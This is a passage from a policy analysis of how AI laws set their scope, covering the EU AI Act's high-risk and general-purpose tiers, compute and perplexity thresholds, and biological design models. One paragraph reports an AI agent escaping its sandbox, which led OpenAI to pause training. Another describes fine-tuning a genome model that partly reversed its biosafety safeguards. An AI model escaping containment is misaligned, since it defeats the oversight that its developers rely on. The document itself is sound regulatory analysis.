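A definition wide enough to include spam filters became acceptable because most of the act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product such as a lift or medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. Article 6(2) adds systems whose intended use appears in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement,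 migration, justice and elections. The Commission estimated that fewer than 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk, according to Renda and Engler.

If the city in the earlier example were in the EU, its benefits office's fraud scorer and four mail sorters would all be AI systems, because they use machine learning. Under the second test, only the fraud scorer would be high-risk, because it affects who receives benefits. The act would therefore place its heavy duties on the fraud scorer and not on the harmless mail sorters. But the spreadsheet that weights applicants' answers would not be AI, so coverage would stay at 60 percent.

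If the definition included spreadsheet formulas and the list of uses stayed the same, the rules would cover both harmful programs but still not the mail sorters. This is a strong argument for a broad definition, because the list already prevents most of the over-inclusion that governments feared. The argument is weaker where a listed area is itself broad. A benefits office, for example, may use dozens of harmless spreadsheets to handle claims, and a broader definition could require someone to check each one.

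The intended use depends largely on how the provider describes its product, which could tempt companies to write descriptions that avoid the high-risk category. To prevent this, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as intended if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule those uses out. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. A customer who turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one can also take on the provider's duties.

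A small difference in use can change whether a system falls within the credit-scoring category. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a system that calculates the risk of a bank's loan portfolio is typically outside the category, but it is included if the bank also uses it to judge individual borrowers.

### The Article 6(3) exemption

Some software in a listed area does only minor work. A program might put job applications into date order, for example, without affecting who gets an interview. Article 6(3) lets a provider treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights. The system must meet one of four conditions:

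- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person reviews it properly.
- It prepares for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

The exemption does not apply to profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* quotes a warning that this matters enormously for hiring and credit decisions. If the bank's regression is an AI system, it could not qualify for the exemption because it estimates how likely each applicant is to default.

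Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. Before releasing the system, they must document their assessment and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. This makes the exemption easier to check than a claim that a product is not AI, which requires no registration.

### Military and national security uses

The 2021 proposal excluded AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Several governments wanted a broader exclusion. Denmark asked for one that covered defence and national security, whether a public body or a private company did the work. France reported that the Commission considered national security to be outside the act "by nature", but that several institutions feared the Court of Justice would disagree unless the text mentioned it. Pingen records that the Council's 2022 position excluded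 national security, defence and military purposes.

The final exclusion, in Article 2(3), covers systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who uses them. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, the act can cover face-recognition software when the police use it to investigate a burglary but not when an intelligence service uses the same software to find a spy. If a company adapts a military system for civilian customers, the act applies to that use.

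The act excludes military AI because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and governments were unwilling to let a product safety law apply to it. The exclusion does not mean that lawmakers judged military AI to be safe. Including these uses would have increased coverage of some very serious harms, but it would also have given many governments a reason to reject the whole act.

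### What the digital omnibus changed

In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to simplify the act before most of its high-risk duties took effect. Parliament approved an amended version in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026 and left Article 3(1) unchanged, but altered several other parts of the act's scope.

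The largest change delayed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for systems in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the regulation are that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

The later dates also exempt more products, because the high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect unless its design changes significantly. A company that first sells a tool for screening job applicants in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to private employers for years without meeting those duties. If public authorities are the intended users, the provider must comply by August 2030.

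The omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The omnibus moved industrial machinery out of the act's main high-risk regime and into the EU's separate machinery law. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028, and if it meets the deadline, the move should reduce coverage only slightly.

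Two of the act's lighter duties were relaxed further. Providers that use the Article 6(3) exemption must still register, but with less information. The act had also required providers and professional users of AI systems to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, which was one of the few duties that depended on the broad definition alone. They now have to take measures to support their staff's learning, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

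The omnibus broadened the act in one area. Since 2 December 2026 the act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them.

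## Training compute as the dividing line

A list of uses, like the EU's, cannot cover a powerful model that has no particular use yet. Since 2023, lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento have identified such models by their training compute.

In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Researchers measure its errors with a number called the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Experiments have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between pretraining compute and the loss. Models with a lower loss also tend to do better at other tasks, including some dangerous ones.

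*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives several practical reasons for using compute. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, so a law can require precautions during training, such as protecting the weights from theft. The cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the total without seeing the model's code or data. A compute threshold is also harder to cheat than a test score, because using the same methods with less compute produces a weaker model, whereas a developer could lower a test score without weakening the model.

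Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. A high threshold therefore spares universities and small firms, and gives them little reason to oppose the law.

### Estimating the total

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of pretraining compute:

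C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, also called weights, and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. That is almost four times the EU's threshold and less than half of California's.

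DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released later that year, has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion of them for each token. The inactive parameters add no computation, so N is 37 billion. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the total is about 3.3 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds. An official who mistakenly used all 671 billion would get 6.0 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold.

An inspector can check a training compute figure against the hardware. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, about 10,000 of these chips would need three months to reach 10^25 operations.

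### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold to US policy in October 2023. Companies had to tell the federal government if they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what they found in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California reused the 10^26 threshold in SB 53.

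Heim and Koessler write that nine months after the order, no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold. The order set this threshold above the existing frontier, so it covered almost no models at first and would cover more as training runs grew. This made it easy for companies to accept. Heim and Koessler consider models beyond the current frontier the most important ones to include, because nobody has yet seen what they can do. But such a threshold does not cover harm from models already in use.

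### The EU's presumption

Less than two months after the executive order, EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act, with a threshold ten times lower. Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs is presumed to have them. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had reported crossing this threshold. They also knew of a few others that were above it according to outside estimates, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

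The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

A provider can rebut the presumption. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue in the notification that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. According to Commission guidance, the extra duties end when the provider hears that the Commission has accepted these arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider cannot safely wait for the answer before complying.

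Heim and Koessler read "most advanced" as relative to other models, so the Commission would have to raise the threshold as the frontier advances. But a model that could help someone attack a hospital's computers is still dangerous after a rival releases a better one. If the Commission considered only a model's rank, it could lift the duties from dangerous models because newer ones were more advanced.

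### What counts toward the total

Under a recital in the AI Act, training compute includes all computation meant to improve a model before its release, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text generated by another model). If a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOPs for pretraining, 1.5 × 10^24 for synthetic data and 1 × 10^24 for fine-tuning, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, just above the threshold, although pretraining alone would have left the model below it.

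Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute. They argued in 2024 that scaling laws describe pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the total, and that many companies may fine-tune the same model. Measuring compute each time would be a burden. The Commission deals with this by treating a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

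A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOPs. A group that fine-tuned the model to write malicious software would need far less. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of pretraining compute and lists it among the ways developers can get around a threshold.

### How compute and danger come apart

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, which imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. At that rate, an ability that first requires 10^26 operations would require only 10^25 about 20 to 27 months later. For example, DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, although it was trained with less than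 a tenth of the compute.

Distillation can also bring a capable model under the threshold. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then uses its outputs to train a smaller "student". *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, points out that the student could be nearly as capable and still fall below 10^25 FLOPs. Suppose a student with 30 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, including 2 trillion generated by a teacher with 400 billion parameters. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOPs. Generating the teacher's text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.6 × 10^24 FLOPs. The total is about a third of the EU's threshold. The recital mentions generating synthetic data but not training the model that generates it, so the teacher's own training may not count. Fenwick adds that regulators could still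 classify the student as having high-impact capabilities based on other evidence, such as benchmark scores.

After pretraining, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning, for instance on mathematics problems. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining could help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOPs, half the EU's threshold, would perform like one trained with 10^26. They still doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations of scaling.

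Evidence from the following two years weakened that expectation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, observes that OpenAI's published figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. It concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. The EU's total counts operations used in reinforcement learning, but it gives each one the same weight as a pretraining operation, even if it adds much more ability.

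People can also use more computing power when they run a model, by letting it reason at length or having it write a hundred answers and keeping the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. The gains have limits, since a model like GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times its normal computing power. If the rule also counted this computing power, a model's status would depend on how each customer used it, which its developer cannot know in advance.

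What a model can do also depends on the software around it. If that software lets it run programs, search documents and retry after an error, it can complete tasks that the same weights cannot complete in a single reply. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. One of its four measures, from a test that allows models only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, showed no such acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that these restrictions may explain the difference.

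These gaps cause a threshold to miss models it should cover, but a fixed threshold also covers more models that it shouldn't as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. A handful were above the EU's threshold in mid-2024, so the number would have roughly doubled every year. Many of the 165 would be well behind the frontier by then. The Commission would have to process their notifications and rebuttals while some of the models it was worried about fell below the threshold.

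### Compute as a first filter

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against the whole approach. Hooker called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Hooker noted that no deployed model met the executive order's criteria, and inferred that its drafters cared more about unforeseen future risks than about harms from existing models. Hooker argued that researchers cannot predict which abilities appear at which scale well enough to justify that priority.

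Heim and Koessler concede much of this. They write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but that each link is imperfect, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They defend using a threshold only to identify which models deserve a closer look, and then testing what those models can do to determine which safeguards they need. A crude measure can justify light duties, such as notification and testing, but seldom expensive ones.

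They add that the alternatives are worse for this first step. A regulator cannot test a model's abilities before the model exists, or count its users before its release. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise says compute thresholds are popular because they easily identify potentially dangerous models in advance, and it recommends closing the loopholes instead of abandoning the thresholds.

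Suppose there are 200 general-purpose models, of which ten are dangerous. A compute threshold selects 30 for testing, including eight of the dangerous ones. The 22 harmless models go through unnecessary tests and are then cleared. The two dangerous models below the threshold are never tested, so no later stage can correct the mistake. A first filter must therefore miss very few dangerous models, even if it includes many harmless ones.

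Heim and Koessler's defence deals well with over-inclusion, but its answer to under-inclusion depends on the factual claim that dangerous abilities appear first in the models with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made that claim when GPT-4 was the standard of comparison, pointing out that the leading language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute. The first model to acquire an ability may still be one of those with the most compute, but the tenth is less likely to be. A developer may have trained it two years later with 90% less compute, and a criminal may find it easier to obtain.

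Cohere, the AI company whose research lab Hooker led, also keeps a role for compute. In *The Limits of Thresholds*, it calls for other ways of choosing models to scrutinise, along with thresholds that change over time and clearer methods of counting FLOPs. If regulators updated the threshold, that would answer some of Hooker's criticism, but it would not account for improvements made after pretraining, which can differ widely between two models with the same compute.

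### Models with unknown compute

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, the sealed environment it was supposed to work in, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The compute used to train these models is unknown. They very likely exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, since outside estimates had already put GPT-4 above it, but it is less certain whether they exceed 10^26.

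Even when a company publishes nothing about its training, the formula shows how much data a model of a given size would need to cross each threshold. A model that activates 50 billion parameters per token would need about 33 trillion training tokens to cross the EU's threshold, roughly twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1, and 333 trillion to cross California's. A model of that size could easily be subject to the EU's extra duties and exempt from California's. If the developer removed documents about cyberattacks from the training data, the model would probably become worse at hacking, but training would take almost as much computation, so a compute threshold would not distinguish between the two versions.

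Without published compute totals, nobody outside the companies can work out which models either threshold covers. The EU's AI Office is better placed, because providers must record the compute they used and hand over the records on request. However, a company that wrongly believes its model is below the threshold has no reason to notify anyone, so the office would have to suspect the mistake before it could ask for the right records.

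### Perplexity as a replacement

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers compare their models by how well they predict text, instead of by how much arithmetic went into them. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one half, its loss is about 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

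OpenAI measures its models' loss, or prediction error, on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Under a plan from Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, developers would not go past an agreed limit until they could monitor their models' behavior well enough.

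Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea a week later in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Other companies would be most likely to fight over these details, so leaving them out makes the proposal easier to endorse, but it also means the proposal does not yet cover anyone.

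Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds a better way to pretrain, even if the number of operations stays the same. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made this argument in a post quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, which also supports publishing the figures. But a regulator would lose some of compute's advantages. A developer can forecast perplexity before training but can measure it only afterwards, and a cloud company cannot confirm it from the use of its chips.

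### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the exchange of data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, the first being that it measures a model before reinforcement learning.

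Anthropic combines its estimates of what models can do into a capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these figures from Kaplan's article:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A law covering every model with a loss below 0.89 would have included OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but left out its o3, which scores twelve points higher. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

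Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate the measured loss. According to oaoage's summary, both a company's training setup and the format of the test can change it. A company could therefore stay within a limit without making its model any less capable.

He also expects that if pretraining stopped at an agreed loss, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". This substitution could leave the public worse off than having no limit if reinforcement learning produces models that are harder to control. Lorica notes that companies might also use the waiting time to develop better training methods.

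Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capabilities index rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the result carries over to the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, because the data come from a period without any limit, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would have more reason to improve everything else.

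Both OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts. But Kaplan's figures are hard to dismiss because they cover OpenAI's models and use OpenAI's preferred measure. Kaplan would combine several measures, and The Rupture Brief reports that he also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

### Making the numbers comparable

Each company tests its models on its own private code, so a loss of 0.80 at OpenAI and a loss of 0.80 at Anthropic are not comparable. Kaplan's article compares only the slopes of the two companies' curves. A law with a single limit would need to use the same test for every company, on text that none of them had used in training.

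A rule based on a model's average loss per token would also have to account for how companies split text into tokens, because different splits change the average. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. The first model's software splits the file into 1,000 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.90. The second's splits it into 900, so its loss per token is 1.00. A drafter could avoid this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

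### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI's figures also suggest that a limit fixed in advance would be hard to set well. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Scaling laws instead predict that the decline will slow down if compute grows steadily, because each further tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

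The sudden change does not prove that AI research itself has sped up sevenfold. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, with the benefit of two years of ordinary research. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, but doubts this explanation, though OpenAI has acknowledged that its test dataset is small.

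Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes stayed on trend and did not show the same break. It also reports a tentative explanation from METR researchers, that models differ in how well they use long outputs. If so, the same fall in loss could improve one model's abilities more than another's.

Whatever its cause, the acceleration would have upset a legislature's planning. Suppose lawmakers had set the limit at a loss of 0.80 on OpenAI's test when the best model had a loss of 0.876. They would have had about three and a half years at the old rate, but six months at the new one, to hire staff and write the detailed rules before a model reached the limit.

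## "General-purpose" models and the specialised models left out

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs applies only to a "general-purpose AI model". If a model does too few kinds of task, its developer has no duties under the act's chapter on general-purpose models, however much computation the training took. Parliament and the Council added this category to the Commission's 2021 draft, and a dispute over it in November 2023 put the whole act at risk.

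### From uses to models

The 2021 draft placed its main duties on whoever sold a finished AI system for a listed use. A company that supplied the model inside that system only had to cooperate with the seller. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an article on the deal that ended the dispute, the Commission was thinking mostly of models trained for one task, such as classifying images. The supplier of a model that reads X-rays knows what its customers will do with it, but a company that releases a model for writing text cannot know whether its customers will build a game, a tutor or a tool for screening job applicants.

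The Council changed its approach with each presidency. Slovenia's text excluded general-purpose AI. France's text extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways. The Czech text kept that idea but left the details to a later decision, which avoided a clash between governments that disagreed about them. Under the Council's approach, a company could escape the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms.

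The governments adopted this position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recall in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the chatbot's popularity surprised EU legislators. Parliament was working more slowly and had time to respond. Its position of June 2023 introduced the term "foundation model" for a large model that other companies can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, however their customers used the models.

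### The dispute of November 2023

After a negotiating session on 24 October 2023, the two sides seemed close to a tiered approach, with stricter duties for some foundation models, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). France then opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Germany and Italy supported it. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which were both building such models, had lobbied against strict rules.

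The three governments set out their position in a joint paper, which Reuters described in the Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards describing what their models can do and where they fail, and there would be no penalties at first. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reports that penalties would follow only after systematic breaches and a study of what had gone wrong.

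Their main argument was that the risk lies in how people apply AI, so the law should regulate applications rather than the technology. This works well for a hiring tool, because the company that sells it can test it on job applications and answer for the results. But a criminal who uses a model will ignore any duty the law imposes, so only the developer can take precautions. The German digital minister, Volker Wissing, also argued on economic grounds that Europe should regulate applications if it wanted to "play in the top AI league worldwide".

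France, Germany and Italy have about 47 percent of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to block the act in the Council. One Parliament official called their paper "a declaration of war", but Parliament could not ignore the three governments.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 with two tiers of binding duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only providers of models with systemic risk have the heavier duties, such as testing. The three governments did not get self-regulation, but providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could not fine providers for another year.

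*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that negotiators discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOPs for separating the tiers before settling on 10^25. The deal set light duties for a broad first tier and stricter duties for a narrow second tier, which was easier to accept than Parliament's plan to make every foundation model developer manage risks.

### Article 3(63) and the 10^23 test

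Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. The definition applies whether the company sells the model, rents access to it or gives it away. It excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before release.

A general-purpose model must be able to perform a wide range of tasks, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concede that nobody can list them all. The non-binding guidelines instead offer an "indicative criterion". A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOPs and it can generate language (including speech and computer code), images from text or video from text. The Commission gives language special weight because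 a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

Under a recital in the EU's AI Act, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on "a large amount of data", should count as general. In April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* put the compute for such a model at about 10^22 FLOPs. The final guidelines raised this to 10^23. The Commission explains that several of its earlier examples were research models from universities and nonprofits, which were not representative of the models the act was meant to cover.

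By the formula from the previous section, a model with a billion parameters would need about 1.7 trillion training tokens to reach the consultation paper's threshold of 10^22 FLOPs. It would need 17 trillion to reach the final threshold of 10^23, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1. The higher threshold also affects larger models. Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 2, a widely used open-weight model from 2023, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, or about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs. That is above the consultation paper's threshold but below the final one.

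A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOPs can still be general-purpose if it handles a wide range of tasks, and a model that passes the Commission's test can still be too specialised to qualify. The Commission gives examples of specialised models trained with 10^24 FLOPs.

| Model | Passes the indicative test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on varied text from the internet | Yes | Likely |
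| Speech transcription | Yes | No |
| Music from prompts and lyrics | Yes | No |
| Chess or video games | No | No |
| Weather | No | No |

The transcription model passes the test because it produces text and used ten times the required compute. But it can only transcribe speech, so it does not meet the definition, which overrides the test. The same reasoning excludes a model that sharpens images. The Commission treats that model as passing the test, although it does not generate images from text.

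The consultation paper also gave a model trained only on code as an example of one that might be too narrow to count as general-purpose. The final guidelines drop this example and state that text includes code. A company whose model only writes software therefore has less reason to think it is exempt, but it still has no clear answer.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies start from someone else's model and train it further. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission uses the one-third rule from the previous section, so if the original training took 3 × 10^25 FLOPs, the threshold for the further training is 10^25 FLOPs.

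The threshold rises with the size of the original model because the same extra training takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a trillion new tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOPs for a model with 10 billion parameters and ten times as much for one with 100 billion. If both models were originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier of either one reaches its threshold at 5 trillion new tokens. In effect, modifiers cross the threshold when their new training uses more than a third as much data as the original training.

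If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOPs (about 3.3 × 10^24) when the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOPs (about 3.3 × 10^22) otherwise. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOPs, the threshold is 10^25 if the modifier knows or can estimate that figure, but only about 3.3 × 10^24 if not. A company that plans a large modification therefore has a reason to ask for the figure.

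A modifier that crosses the threshold usually has to document only its changes and new data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified version does too, and the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

The consultation paper proposed a further test for modifications that bring a model's total compute above 10^25 FLOPs. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOPs and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. Under the consultation paper, the second company would have had systemic-risk duties, because nobody had assessed the original model for such risks. The final guidelines do not include this test among the rules for modifiers. Since the addition is only 31 percent of the original compute, the second company would probably have no duties as a provider.

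### Small fine-tuned models

Most modifications are far smaller than this. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, on a billion tokens of conversations to imitate a bank's staff. Training the original model used 1.8 × 10^23 FLOPs, and the fine-tuning used 1.8 × 10^19, or one ten-thousandth as much. The company would have to use more than 3,000 times as much data to become a provider under the one-third rule.

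The act might still apply to the finished product. A chatbot normally has to tell people they are talking to a machine, and the high-risk rules would apply if a bank used the model to assess borrowers. But the company that fine-tuned the model has no duty under the general-purpose chapter to document the change or test whether the new version helps fraudsters. The original developer must document its own model, but below the systemic-risk tier it has no duty to test for such misuse either.

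The Commission's choice is easy to defend, because companies and hobbyists fine-tune models all the time and most of the resulting versions are harmless. A rule that covered all of them would be burdensome and would create many opponents. But the Commission's choice leaves out small changes that remove a model's safeguards. California's governor raised a related concern about small specialised models when he vetoed SB 1047.

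### Biological design models

Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. They can predict how a mutation will affect an organism, or propose a new sequence with a desired function. Drug researchers use them to design proteins, and the same abilities could help someone make a toxin or a virus more dangerous.

Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOPs for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. A Chinese protein model, xTrimoPGLM, had already passed it, although the order could not compel a company outside US jurisdiction to report. Later models used more compute. EvolutionaryScale published the compute figure for its ESM3 model, and the figures for the other two are estimates calculated with the formula from model size and training data.

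| Model | Year | Learns from | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM | 2023 | Proteins | about 6 × 10^23 |
| ESM3 | 2024 | Proteins | about 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Evo 2 | 2025 | DNA | about 2.2 × 10^24 |

All three exceed the order's biological threshold but are well below the EU's 10^25 threshold. The reporting duty ended when President Trump revoked the order.

Evidence of what these models can do has also grown. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, the nonprofit that led the development of Evo 2, reported using Evo models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The experiment shows that a model can write a complete working viral genome. It does not show that a novice could make a human pathogen, because these viruses are harmless to people and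 have very small genomes, and the researchers were experts with a laboratory.

Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data to make the model less useful for causing harm. Black and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller version of the model on 110 viruses that infect people (*Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, 2025). It became better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it had not seen. It could also identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade immunity, though only slightly better than chance. The fine-tuning partly reversed the safeguard, using far less compute than the one-third rule would require before anyone had a new duty.

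The AI Act may not cover Evo 2. Its training compute is more than 20 times the 10^23 threshold, but it generates DNA sequences, and the Commission's test is for models that generate language, images or video. Its tasks of finding genes, predicting the effects of mutations and designing genomes all belong to one field, and the Commission excludes a weather model for its narrowness, although a regulator could argue that Evo 2's tasks are a wide range. The act also excludes AI used solely for research, as the Council of the EU noted when it announced the 2023 deal, and many biological models may qualify for that exclusion.

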